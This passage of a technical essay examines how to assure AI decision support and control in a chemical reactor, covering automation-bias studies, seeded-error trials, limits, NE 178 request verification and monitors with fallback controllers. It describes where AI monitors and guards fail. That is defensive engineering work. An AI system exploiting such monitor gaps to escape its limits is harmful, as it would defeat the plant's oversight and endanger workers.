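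Neither error is inevitable, and in simulated control rooms AI support has improved people's performance. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed data from 87 of them. The participants were master's students in chemical engineering and some staff, with a mean age of 25. One group had basic alarms, a second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault early and listed the recovery steps.

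In two scenarios about the pressure in a storage tank, the group with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and faced fewer alarms. In the remaining scenario, which resembles the reactor's ten minutes, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the plant's reactor amid a flood of alarms, and participants had to hold it steady for 18 minutes. The AI made no significant difference in that scenario, except that its users acknowledged more alarms. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it doesn't support relying on AI advice in the kind of emergency where the reactor's operator would most want it.

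Sorting the alarms by priority did reduce errors in the overheating scenario. The evidence is weak, because Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 statistical tests for each pair of groups, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance. But owner-operators need this kind of comparison, because they have to explain why they chose an AI over a conventional improvement.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 participants on a simulation of the same process. They found that AI support lowered participants' perceived workload and improved their situational awareness. The two studies come from the same research project, so they are not fully independent evidence. Abbas and colleagues also summarise a nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify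 the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students' errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and their accuracy rose by 18%.

### Experiments in which the advice was wrong

Amazu and colleagues compared advice only with no advice, so an owner-operator cannot learn from their results how much wrong advice people accept. Medical research has better data on this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

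| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was incorrect, although they had the image in front of them as independent information.

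Other studies give very different rates for how often people accept wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medical consultation, cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

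Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies count. The 6% covers only people who had been right and changed their minds, while the mammogram figures include images that the radiologists might have misjudged without any suggestion. No published rate can be used as the reactor's acceptance rate, but the range makes a rate of one half look plausible.

People do not always follow an AI's wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. If the wrong answers had drawn people away from right ones, their accuracy on those questions would have fallen. The paper, however, interprets the difference between the two results as a sign of overreliance.

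In the same study, some people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answer. This avoided the asymmetry, but where the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its answers. Hiding the recommendation until the operator has decided may therefore remove much of the benefit along with the danger.

Adding a second person may not help much either. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites flight-simulator research in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. In the same research, participants who had learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better. Training is therefore worthwhile, but *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes from the medical literature that no measure reliably removes the bias. An operator responding to a reactor alarm faces a heavy workload, complex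 tasks and time pressure, all of which make the bias more likely according to the same paper.

### How far students and simulators can stand in for operators

Students probably accept more wrong advice than experienced operators would. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 across the whole sample, which included them. Correct feedback raised both figures by about 13 points. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors were wrong 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, and online crowd workers were wrong 75.5% of the time. Expertise reduced the error in both studies, as it did among the radiologists, but much of it remained.

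Simulators, by contrast, overstate how often operators catch wrong advice. Participants in an experiment are usually rested, know somebody is watching, and expect something to go wrong. The reactor's operator may be in the seventh hour of a night shift, after a year of good recommendations, with a production target to meet. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust, and the reactor's AI would make that many in about four days.

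These two biases will not cancel out. An experiment with students is good evidence about which of two screen designs works better, because the bias affects both designs, but it is poor evidence of how often a particular plant's operators accept hazardous advice. Licensed operators at a nuclear plant differ even more from master's students, because they have long training and regular testing.

### What operators can and cannot check

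Advice is harder to check than information, because an operator can look up a past temperature but has to judge the reasons behind a recommended setpoint. Adelard recommends that screens label AI-generated content and help users give it less weight than more trustworthy information beside it. Adelard admits this is hard when the whole purpose of the AI is to make information easier to read.

Adelard describes several causes of overreliance, most of them reasonable but mistaken inferences. Operators may assume that the AI works equally well in all conditions, or that it has considered everything they can see. They may doubt their own ability at a complex task. They may also trust the AI on a borderline case because it did well on easy ones. At the reactor, operators will already trust an AI that gave good advice all winter when the first hot week comes and the warm cooling water takes it outside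 most of the data it learned from.

Operators can also use an AI too little. If it raises many false alarms, they may start to ignore real ones, and if it makes an early mistake on a task that looks simple, they can lose confidence in it permanently. This limits how much an owner-operator can encourage suspicion. Operators who reject all of the AI's advice will never act on bad advice, but the plant then pays for a system that brings it no benefit.

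According to Adelard, explaining why the AI recommends 78 °C helps an operator judge the advice only if the explanation is correct and the operator can understand it, and current "explainable" AI does not meet this standard. The model's behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from an understanding of the plant that an explanation could describe. Some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier for people to follow.

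Another problem at the reactor is that the language model writes the reason for a number that the predictive model calculated. The reason may be sound chemistry but unrelated to the calculation. Explanations also failed to protect people in *AI Knows Best?*, where wrong suggestions led to wrong decisions whether they came as labels alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

A confidence score does not solve this either. Adelard warns that such a score is at best an approximation, and that nobody should interpret it as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. If the screen shows "95% confident", safety analysts cannot assume that one in 20 such recommendations is wrong.

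Operators could make better use of a prediction they can test. The AI could state with its advice that the cooling water should warm by about 11 degrees within 20 minutes of the change, and the operator could check this on the control-room screen. This check would catch the failing pump, but not every error. It works only after the operator has acted, so it suits small changes that the operator can undo. Adelard recommends that users be able to return to a trusted state, which here means the old settings of 10 tonnes an hour and 80 °C.

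Adelard also points out that some AI errors have no visible symptoms, because a wrong but highly plausible output looks just like a right one. An operator who checks only when something looks odd will miss these errors.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

Suppose the AI gets the cause right this time. It reports that the cooling pump is failing and recommends starting the standby pump while keeping the feed at 11 tonnes an hour. The operator carefully checks the cooling water, finds that the flow has dropped, trusts the recommendation more as a result, and accepts it. But the check confirmed only the diagnosis, and the recommended action is a bad one because the standby pump takes 12 minutes to reach full flow and the reactor will reach 100 °C in 10 minutes.

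An AI can also give good advice when it cannot identify the fault, for example by recommending that the operator cut the feed and call an engineer.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the action separately from the diagnosis. It turns each piece of advice into an action record, a structured form that states the proposed action and its values, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks made, the AI's authority, its confidence, and how to reverse the action. Software then tests the record against a plant profile, which is a file engineers have written to describe the rules, procedures and process behaviour for one kind of plant.

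The framework has three levels of authority. At A0 (advisory), the AI may explain, set priorities, and recommend verification or escalation to someone more senior, but may not give direct changes to the plant as executable instructions. At A1 (supervised), it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2 (constrained autonomous), it may propose actions within a predefined operating range, subject to hard safety limits. The reactor's AI proposes exact setpoints for the operator to accept, so it seems closer to A1 than A0, even though its owner-operator calls it advisory.

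Five pass-or-fail gates come next. The last column applies them to the advice about the standby pump.

| Gate | Question | The standby pump advice |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Passes if it names the pump and the feed rate |
| T1 | Does current, valid evidence support it? | Passes if the flow reading is recent and the sensor sound |
| T2 | Does it address the hazard well enough to justify the action? | Passes, because it identifies the loss of cooling |
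| T3 | Do the AI's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action? | Fails if the procedure is to cut the feed first |
| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | Fails, because the reactor reaches 100 °C before the pump reaches full flow |

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score. Records that pass all five are ranked by usefulness (T5), and a separate audit trail (T6) lets a reviewer reconstruct the verdict. The overall score is a weighted average in which physical consequences have a weight of 0.30. Without the gates, advice that scored zero on physical consequences and full marks on everything else would still get 0.70, a fairly high score for an action that overheats the reactor.

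Two other rules suit the reactor well. The plant profile fixes how far ahead the T4 check extends, so the AI cannot pass by considering only the first five minutes. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions, so the AI is not penalized for declining to recommend a setting when the evidence is poor.

*ADMITBench* is a draft white paper from August 2026, with two authors from a company called Refiant and two from Imperial College London. It comes with two plant profiles, one for a jacket-cooled reactor much like the example here and one for a distillation column. In one of the column's cases, the AI lacks the authority to act and must escalate. Both profiles come from the same project, all the test cases are public, and Misra and colleagues list evaluations of actual models among their next steps. They state that a verdict is only as good as the rules in the profile, and they do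 not claim human-factors adequacy or readiness for deployment.

An owner-operator could use such a framework to filter the AI's advice or compare two products, but it cannot show that an operator would reject the advice that fails. To test that, the owner-operator could present the plant's own operators with recommendations that pass T2 but fail T4, since these errors are plausible.

### Measuring how often operators accept hazardous advice

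In a seeded-error trial, operators work on a simulator with the AI's usual screen, and trainers slip in some recommendations they know are hazardous. The main result is the share of these that the operators accept. The participants should be the people who will run the plant, from all shifts, because the assurance case relies on them.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, has a sensible design. Its simulated AI was right 75% of the time, which gave enough errors to measure overreliance without destroying participants' trust. Its wrong recommendations were about borderline decisions, so they looked realistic. The researchers told participants that the system might make mistakes, but not how often.

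The trial also needs to compare decisions made with and without the AI's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has users decide before they see the AI's answer, and defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers to which they switch. This isolates the effect of the advice, but operators who have just committed to a decision may scrutinise the AI more than they would at work. The owner-operator could instead give some crews the same situations without advice and compare the results.

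The pass mark has to come from the plant's safety analysis. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of language models in industrial tasks, lists criteria that researchers have used for excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than the AI is right and accepting wrong advice more often than correct advice. Suppose the AI is right 99.9% of the time, and the reactor's operators accept 90% of its sound recommendations and 50% of its hazardous ones. The operators meet neither criterion for excessive reliance, yet they still let through half of the hazardous advice. The same study measured reliance by asking participants how willing they were to rely on the system, which is no substitute for counting the recommendations that operators accept.

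If the operators alone had to meet the target set earlier for the reactor, they could accept no more than one in 100 hazardous recommendations. To show this with 95% confidence, the owner-operator would need to seed 299 errors and find that the operators accepted none of them. A plant with 20 operators could do this with about 15 errors each, though repeated trials of the same person provide less evidence than trials of different people. If an operator accepted even one error, the owner-operator would need a longer trial or a different argument.

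Even a perfect result in the simulator could overstate how well operators catch hazardous advice at the plant. The simulator's AI might be wrong one time in four, whereas the real one gives hazardous advice one time in 1,000, and people tend to look harder for errors when they see them often. A trial at the real rate would need 299,000 recommendations, as many as the plant receives in 299 years. Running the trial at two rates, say one error in four and one in 20, would partly address the problem. If operators accept a larger share of hazardous advice when it is rarer, they probably accept an even larger share at the plant.

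### Limiting what the AI may recommend

Few owner-operators will find that their operators reject 99 of every 100 hazardous recommendations. Conventional limits can block much of the hazardous advice before operators see it. If a limit blocks 98% of it and operators reject half of the rest, 1% is accepted. This estimate is optimistic, because the advice that gets past the limit is likely to be the least obviously hazardous.

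The feed limit has to reflect the hazard, which varies with the temperature of the cooling water. The heat the jacket can remove at full flow depends on the difference in temperature between the reactor and the water. With the reactor at 80 °C and the water at 20 °C, the difference is 60 degrees. On a hot day, with water at 30 °C, it is 50, so the jacket loses a sixth of its capacity. If it could handle 12 tonnes of feed an hour in spring, it can now handle only 10. A fixed limit of 12 would let through a hazardous recommendation of 11 on the hot day. A fixed limit of 10 would be safe on both days, but in spring it would block the extra output the company bought the AI to get. Adelard describes the same trade-off between tight limits and the benefit of an AI.

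A limit that changes with the water temperature avoids most of this conflict, and its calculation is simple enough for engineers to test in the ordinary way. It belongs in the control system, where it checks every number the operator types, whether or not the AI suggested it. A limit inside the AI's own software could fail together with the AI.

The owner-operator can also restrict when the AI gives advice. Once the 90 °C alarm sounds, the AI's screen could stop showing recommended settings and display only the readings and the written procedure. The language model could still find documents but not offer a reason to wait. The plant would lose some benefit, since AI support helped in the simpler scenarios of Amazu and colleagues, but operators would no longer have to check advice when they have one minute to spare.

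### Whether the operator is a barrier or a route

People who defend advisory AI often argue that a trained operator is a sufficient barrier against wrong advice. They say the operator knows things the AI does not, such as which valve has been sticking, and will reject an absurd setpoint at once. Plants also already rely on operators to respond to alarms. On this view, operators have always had to weigh several opinions, and the AI adds one more.

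The opposing view is that the AI controls the plant through the operator. An operator who enters nearly every recommendation passes on the AI's output as a direct connection would, only more slowly, and the reactor warms by the same amount whoever is blamed afterwards. The mammogram experiment supports this view, because experienced professionals repeated most of the errors they were shown despite having the evidence in front of them.

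Both views depend on the share of hazardous advice that operators reject, so an owner-operator can test them against each other by measuring it. At 0%, operators pass all the hazardous advice on to the plant. At 50%, they halve the risk, which is useful but well short of the tenfold reduction that the reactor's alarm provides. They would have to reject 90% to match the alarm. The share will also differ between kinds of advice. The same person may always reject a setpoint of 95 °C but always accept 11 tonnes an hour on a hot day.

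Until it has run the trials, the owner-operator should assume that the operator will act on wrong advice rather than catch it. If that assumption is too pessimistic, the plant has some limits it did not need, but wrongly relying on the operator to catch hazardous advice leaves the trip as the only protection.

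## What more is needed once the AI can influence control

Suppose the reactor's owner-operator lets the AI enter its chosen settings directly instead of having a person type them in. This requires a connection that carries the settings from the AI into the control system, so the first premise of the read-only case, that nothing can flow back to the plant, is false by design.

Most of the evidence for a read-only case concerns the boundary and the people who read the advice. A case for an AI that influences control also has to cover every output that can reach the plant, however unlikely the AI is to produce it. If the AI sends its setpoint as a 16-bit number, the link can carry 65,536 values. The owner-operator has to show that each one is either harmless or blocked, even if the AI has only sent values between 78 and 82.

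In the opinion piece *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, the consultant Koelemij (2026) argues that risk comes more from an AI's authority (what it may change) than from its capability. As an AI gets closer to direct control, the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter. Koelemij would let AI optimise a process but never protect it, so the AI should have no means of changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing a safeguard. The reactor's owner-operator follows that rule in all the designs below. The AI may change the feed rate, the temperature setpoint or the cooling valve, but it has no access to the trip or the relief valve.

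### A person approves each write

The AI proposes 11 tonnes an hour and 78 °C, the operator presses "accept", and software writes both values to the control system. The operator is still the check on bad advice, so the owner-operator still needs the seeded-error trials. It also needs evidence about the software behind the button:

- **Nothing changes without approval.** Engineers attempt writes from the AI's account with no approval, and with an old approval used a second time.
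- **The value written is the value shown.** The control-room screen reads the new setpoint back from the controller without using the AI's software.
- **An approval expires.** If the operator approves a change at 14:00 and a network fault delays it until 14:20, the cooling water may have warmed in the meantime. The software should discard the approval after, say, one minute.

Because approving a change takes little effort, the owner-operator may be tempted to let the AI propose changes more often. At one proposal every five minutes, the AI would make about 105,000 a year instead of 1,000. If one in 1,000 were still hazardous and operators still accepted half of those, demands from bad advice would rise from 0.5 to about 53 a year. The assurance case therefore needs a cap on the number of proposals, and the trials have to run at the pace operators will face.

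Researchers at Warsaw University of Technology plan to move to this design for a particle detector at CERN. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model assistant for the operators of the Fast Interaction Trigger, which the ALICE experiment needs to record physics data. In the pilot, the assistant can query live readings, alarm histories and documents but cannot carry out any control action. Later, operators will get buttons for a few pre-approved procedures, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions. The assistant only chooses from this list of procedures, each of which is a separate piece of software that engineers can test on its own.

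Only staff with the right role can see or use a button. Before confirming, the operator sees the assistant's reasons and a preview of the exact low-level operations. The command service then checks the state of the detector and blocks the command if, for example, the particle beam is in an unexpected condition. This check works even if the operator confirms without reading the preview.

The plan uses "read-only" more loosely than the reactor's owner-operator does. From the first prototype, the assistant publishes a health status that the control room's supervisory software receives and displays. The assistant cannot operate equipment that way, but data does flow from the AI into the control system. The planned evaluation also has a gap, because it relies on operators to rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and an operator whom the assistant has misled will probably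 rate a wrong suggestion as correct.

### The AI writes within fixed limits

In this design no operator approves the changes, and conventional logic outside the AI rejects any setting beyond fixed limits. Suppose the AI may choose a feed rate between 9 and 12 tonnes an hour and a temperature setpoint between 78 and 82 °C. If the reactor is safe at every combination of feed rate and setpoint within those limits, the owner-operator can tolerate anything the AI sends.

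A limit on each setting is not enough to establish this. If the cooling fails, the trip cannot stop the feed already in the vessel from reacting, and the amount of unreacted feed depends on both settings. Suppose feed takes six minutes on average to react at 80 °C and seven minutes at 78 °C, and the process engineers calculate that the reactor can withstand the heat from at most 1.3 tonnes of it. The amount of unreacted feed is roughly the feed rate multiplied by the reaction time. On a cold day, when the jacket has cooling to spare, the figures are:

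| Feed (tonnes an hour) | Setpoint | Unreacted feed | Within 1.3 tonnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 °C | 1.00 tonnes | Yes |
| 12 | 80 °C | 1.20 tonnes | Yes |
| 10 | 78 °C | 1.17 tonnes | Yes |
| 12 | 78 °C | 1.40 tonnes | No |

A feed of 12 tonnes is safe at 80 °C, and a setpoint of 78 °C is safe with 10 tonnes, but 12 tonnes at 78 °C is unsafe. Nothing on the operator's screen would look wrong, because the temperature would be steady and lower than usual. The AI's typical recommendation, 11 tonnes at 78 °C, gives 1.28 tonnes and is only just acceptable.

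The owner-operator could lower the feed limit to 11 tonnes an hour, which would make every combination of settings safe but give up a tonne an hour at 80 °C. Or the logic could calculate the unreacted feed and reject any pair of settings that would leave more than 1.3 tonnes. That would allow 12 tonnes an hour at 80 °C and about 11.1 at 78 °C.

The order of changes matters too. To move from 12 tonnes at 80 °C to 10 tonnes at 78 °C, the AI has to reduce the feed first. If it lowers the setpoint first, the reactor passes through 12 tonnes at 78 °C, which is unsafe even though the old and new settings are both safe. The speed of changes needs a limit for a similar reason. Adelard warns that an AI's output can be very sensitive to noise in its inputs, so it may oscillate even when the true signal is constant. An AI that kept switching between 78 and 82 °C would let unreacted feed build up at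 the lower temperature and then react quickly at the higher one.

With two settings, engineers can test every combination in a simulator. In steps of 0.1, the feed has 31 possible values and the setpoint 41, which makes 1,271 combinations. The simulator can run each one with failed cooling and with water at several temperatures. Ten settings of 40 values each would have about 10,000 trillion combinations, and a simulator that tested a million a second would need more than 300 years. Adelard therefore expects this argument to work only for simple outputs or where something physical limits the effect, such as a valve that cannot pass more than a certain flow.

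### NAMUR's controlled route back to the plant

An owner-operator can base the return path on an existing recommendation, NAMUR's NE 178, *Verification of Request*. It describes how software outside the core control system can request a change without direct access to a controller. NAMUR lists it among the recommendations that make up its open architecture.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, set out the steps from a draft. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* has since announced the final version, which may differ in detail. If the reactor's AI asked for a feed of 11 tonnes and a setpoint of 78 °C, the request would go through these steps:

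1. **Authentication.** The AI's software identifies itself to a verification server with a password or certificate. If this fails, it gets no reply.
2. **Verification.** The server tests the request against true-or-false rules written by the plant's owner, such as "the feed is between 9 and 12 tonnes an hour".
3. **Mapping.** A server translates the request into changes to particular variables in the control system, so the AI does not need to know how the plant's controllers work.
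4. **Acceptance.** The server checks that the plant is ready for the change. It might refuse if a person who has to be present is absent.
5. **Mapping check.** The server checks that the changes are still needed and that all of them are possible. If one is not, it rejects the whole request.
6. **Feedback.** The AI learns the result, and the system stores every request and reply with its time.

The all-or-nothing rule would help at the reactor. If the AI asked to go from 12 tonnes at 80 °C to 10 tonnes at 78 °C and only the temperature setpoint could change, carrying out that half of the request would create the unsafe combination of 12 tonnes at 78 °C. The rule does not set the order of the changes, so the owner-operator still has to specify that the feed goes down first.

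Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the steps on a model of a water tank. The outside application could only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed. The server closed the valve only if the water level was more than halfway between its minimum and maximum. Someone who understood the tank had to write that rule. The reactor's server would also pass 12 tonnes at 78 °C unless an engineer had written a rule about unreacted feed.

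Industry may still have little operating experience with NE 178. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request*, an undated article by the automation supplier, describes a guard that passes a value only if it is encrypted, falls within a specified range and comes from a registered application. The article adds that no complete application of this kind had yet been implemented commercially.

### The AI controls freely under a monitor

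The AI could also move the cooling valve itself, in place of the temperature controller. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes how to do this as an upgrade to an existing plant. The old controller stays installed. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the process and selects whether the AI or the old controller will command the equipment in the next cycle. Because this selection depends on how the AI affects the process, the AI can issue any command until the process gets close to a limit.

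When a plant has no separate safety system, Winther and Fredriksen would require evidence for three claims. The first is that the monitor detects when the process is outside defined bounds and hands control to the old controller before the process becomes unsafe. The second is that the old controller can then keep the process safe. The third is that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail. The reactor has a separate safety system, but its owner-operator needs the same three claims to keep the number of demands on the trip low.

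#### What the monitor has to detect

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, each with its own weakness.

| Monitor | What it checks | At the reactor | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are ones the AI can handle | The cooling water is no warmer than in the training data | Unfamiliar combinations of inputs are hard to define and detect |
| Health | The AI's internal state | The AI's stated confidence in its prediction | It usually depends on the AI, so both can fail together |
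| Behaviour | The AI's outputs and whether they stay within safe bounds | Temperature and unreacted feed stay below their limits | Tight bounds remove some of the AI's benefit |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. The reactor's main protection should therefore be a behaviour monitor with its own sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in their dependability report that a guard can be no more reliable than its information about the world. A self-driving car's guard may need AI to recognise a pedestrian, and they do not think engineers can yet assure such perception.

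Process plants are comparatively easy to monitor. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a reactor core, without a detailed picture of its interior. The chemical reactor's monitor also needs only a few ordinary sensors.

The monitor must calculate the amount of unreacted feed as well as measure the temperature. With 12 tonnes of unreacted feed at 78 °C, the temperature looks normal, but if the cooling fails, neither the old controller nor the trip can prevent the accident. The monitor must hand control to the old controller early enough for it to recover the plant.

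#### How soon it has to act

The worst thing the AI could do with the cooling valve is close it. Suppose the temperature then rises by 2 °C a minute. The monitor takes 30 seconds to confirm that the rise is not sensor noise, and handing over control and moving the valve take another 30 seconds. The reactor keeps warming for about three minutes after the cooling returns. If it warms at the full rate throughout, it gains 8 °C in those four minutes.

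The monitor has to act before the temperature reaches 82 °C, only two degrees above normal, to keep it below the 90 °C alarm. If the monitor waits until 92 °C, the alarm has already sounded and the temperature goes on to reach the 100 °C trip.

A fixed threshold of 82 °C would cause many unnecessary handovers. The monitor could instead use the current rate of rise to forecast the temperature four minutes ahead, and hand over if the forecast reaches 90 °C. It would then allow a steady 84 °C but hand over at 82 °C if the temperature were rising by 2 °C a minute. The forecast can be wrong if the temperature suddenly starts rising faster, so the engineers have to test it against the fastest rise the AI can cause. Winther and Fredriksen regard the speed of the process as the key question for any plant without a separate safety system. A handover that takes a minute is too slow if the process can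 become unsafe in ten seconds.

#### What it falls back to

The reactor's fallback is the old controller at the trusted settings of 10 tonnes an hour and 80 °C. This works if the AI caused the problem. If the cooling pump has failed, no controller can restore the cooling by opening the valve, so the monitor also needs a rule for cutting the feed.

Handing control from the AI to the old controller can itself cause a disturbance. Suppose the AI is holding the cooling valve 70% open, while the old controller, which has not been tracking the valve's position, would set it to 40%. At the handover the valve would start to close just when the reactor needs more cooling. The old controller therefore has to track the valve's actual position while it is idle. After a handover, a person should find the cause before returning control to the AI, or the same fault may repeat within minutes.

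Adelard doubts that most plants will have a conventional fallback, because plants normally use AI for tasks that conventional software cannot do. It expects the AI to hand over to a person instead. At the reactor, that person would have to notice the problem, understand it and act within the one minute that the calculation allows for detection and handover.

Google's data-centre cooling system combined limits on the AI with a fallback. At first the AI gave recommendations that operators carried out, and in 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could switch back to the earlier, conventional rules at any time.

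### Why testing cannot carry the case

An owner-operator might hope to avoid this analysis by running the AI for long enough without a dangerous failure. The lower the failure rate the owner-operator wants to claim, the longer the AI must run.

IEC 61508-1 restricts that claim for a control system that the plant does not designate as safety-related. According to Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a manufacturer's summary of clause 7.5.2.4, the plant must assume a dangerous failure rate higher than 0.00001 an hour, or about one failure in 11 years. It must also show that the system achieves the assumed rate, and identify all reasonably foreseeable ways it could fail dangerously. A forum text, Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, gives the same limit. To claim a lower rate, the plant must treat the control system as safety-related and meet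 much stricter requirements.

Suppose the owner-operator wants to show that the AI's rate is at or below this limit, the best that an ordinary control system may claim. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.00001 an hour, the owner-operator needs a test so long that a system at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

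*t* = ln(20) / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 hours, or about 34 years.

A single failure during the test would extend it to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. The test hours must also include hot days, start-ups and failing pumps in realistic proportions, and somebody has to recognise every dangerous failure. Thirty-four identical reactors could complete the test in a year, but all of them would have to run an untested AI. A simulator could run faster than real time, but the result would then depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the reactor, especially during rare faults.

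Each change to the model restarts the count of operating time, because nobody can predict how retraining will change the AI's behaviour. If the supplier retrains it every three months and a version runs without failure until it is replaced, the owner-operator can be 95% confident only that the version's failure rate is below 12 a year.

The same arithmetic applies to trials in real plants. In 2022 Yokogawa reported that its AI had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The trial showed that such control is possible, but even 35 days without a failure can show only that the failure rate was below about 31 a year.

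The owner-operator could claim a higher failure rate. It would need only about 3,000 hours, or four months, to show fewer than 0.001 dangerous failures an hour. But that rate would allow almost nine failures a year. If they all placed demands on the trip, the owner-operator would have to reassess the trip, because its grade is based on no more than about one demand a year.

Testing is more useful for the monitor and the limits, which engineers can understand from their design. According to a statistical result that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, if engineers are already 95% confident that a component has no faults, a period without failures makes it likely that the component will run ten times as long again without one. For example, 10,000 hours without a failure might support a claim that a conventional monitor will run another 100,000 hours without one. Engineers cannot apply this result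 to the AI, because nobody has grounds for 95% confidence that it has no faults.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen conclude that engineers should aim for safe use of AI more than for safe AI. To make the AI itself safe, engineers would have to constrain it until they could verify it, and it would lose much of the ability that made it worth using. In Winther and Fredriksen's view, the reason for using AI in a plant is usually something other than safety. Their example is a car in which AI runs the adaptive cruise control while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If a plant has an independent safety function, they regard the AI as mainly a reliability problem, because bad control would stop production too often without making the plant dangerous.

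That last step is true only while demands on the safety system stay rare, because the trip fails on some of them. Winther and Fredriksen partly allow for this. They keep the monitor and the old controller to limit the number of trips, and they acknowledge that adding the AI could affect safety. They leave out the interaction between people and AI, so their argument does not cover an operator who stops watching the temperature because the AI is in control.

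Safe use is still the better aim for the reactor, because its owner-operator can produce the evidence for it. Engineers can test a monitor, a limit and a trip, but they have no comparable way to show that the AI will always choose well. Aiming for safe use also makes retraining easier to manage. A proof that every permitted combination is safe remains valid whatever the new model does, so the owner-operator only has to remeasure what depends on the AI's quality, such as how often the monitor takes over.

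If safe use matters most, bounded control with an independent safety system may be easier to justify than unbounded advice. Suppose the AI drives the reactor towards a limit once a month, and the monitor fails to hand over control one time in ten. The remaining safeguards then face 1.2 demands a year. The operator did not choose the settings, so the alarm still counts as a safeguard. If the alarm fails to prevent an accident one time in ten, and the trip and relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, the accident frequency is 1.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000012 a year. This is about a quarter of the earlier figure for hazardous advice that the operator accepts. The estimate assumes that the monitor, alarm, trip and relief valve fail independently, and that the operator stays alert enough to respond.

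The range of possible outputs supports the same conclusion, because engineers can check every pair of numbers that the AI in bounded control can send, but not every sentence that a language model might write.

This comparison leaves out that limited control needs a connection into the control system, which an intruder could use, and that it lets the AI act many times an hour with nobody looking at each change. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets limited control against unlimited advice. If the predictive model only displays its two numbers, and the control system applies the same limits to whatever the operator types, the plant gets the protection of the limits without the connection. For the reactor, limited advice is therefore the easiest to justify. Limited control comes next, and it may well be easier to justify than a language model that answers any question during an alarm.

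### The evidence each design needs

| Evidence about | Read-only advice | A person approves each write | The AI writes within limits | The AI controls under a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path to the plant | Nothing can flow back | Nothing changes without a fresh approval | The AI can write only the permitted settings | The monitor can disconnect the AI at any moment |
| The AI's outputs | Operators or limits stop hazardous advice | The same, and the value written is the value shown | Every combination, and every order of changes, is safe | The old controller can recover from every state the monitor allows |
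| Timing | The screen shows how old the data is | Approvals expire before conditions change | Settings cannot change too fast | Detection, handover and recovery finish before the process becomes unsafe |
| People | Seeded-error trials | Seeded-error trials at the real pace of approvals | Operators can notice a problem and switch the AI off | Operators can run the plant on the old controller |
| Loss of the AI | The plant runs as before | The last approved settings stay in place | The settings return to trusted values in a safe order | The old controller takes over without a jolt |
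| The safety system | It is independent of the AI, and the analysis counts demands from bad advice | The same | The same, and the AI cannot change the limits | The same, and it is independent of the monitor |
| A new version of the AI | Repeat the trials | Repeat the trials | Keep the proof of the limits, and measure demands again | Keep the proof of the monitor, and measure handovers and demands again |

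## Keeping the boundary in place as the plant and the AI change

Part of the AI's assurance case expires when the supplier installs a new version, whatever authority the AI has. Changes to the plant, its network or its staff can also undermine a case that was sound when the owner-operator approved it. The fifth premise of the read-only argument is therefore that the other four stay true.

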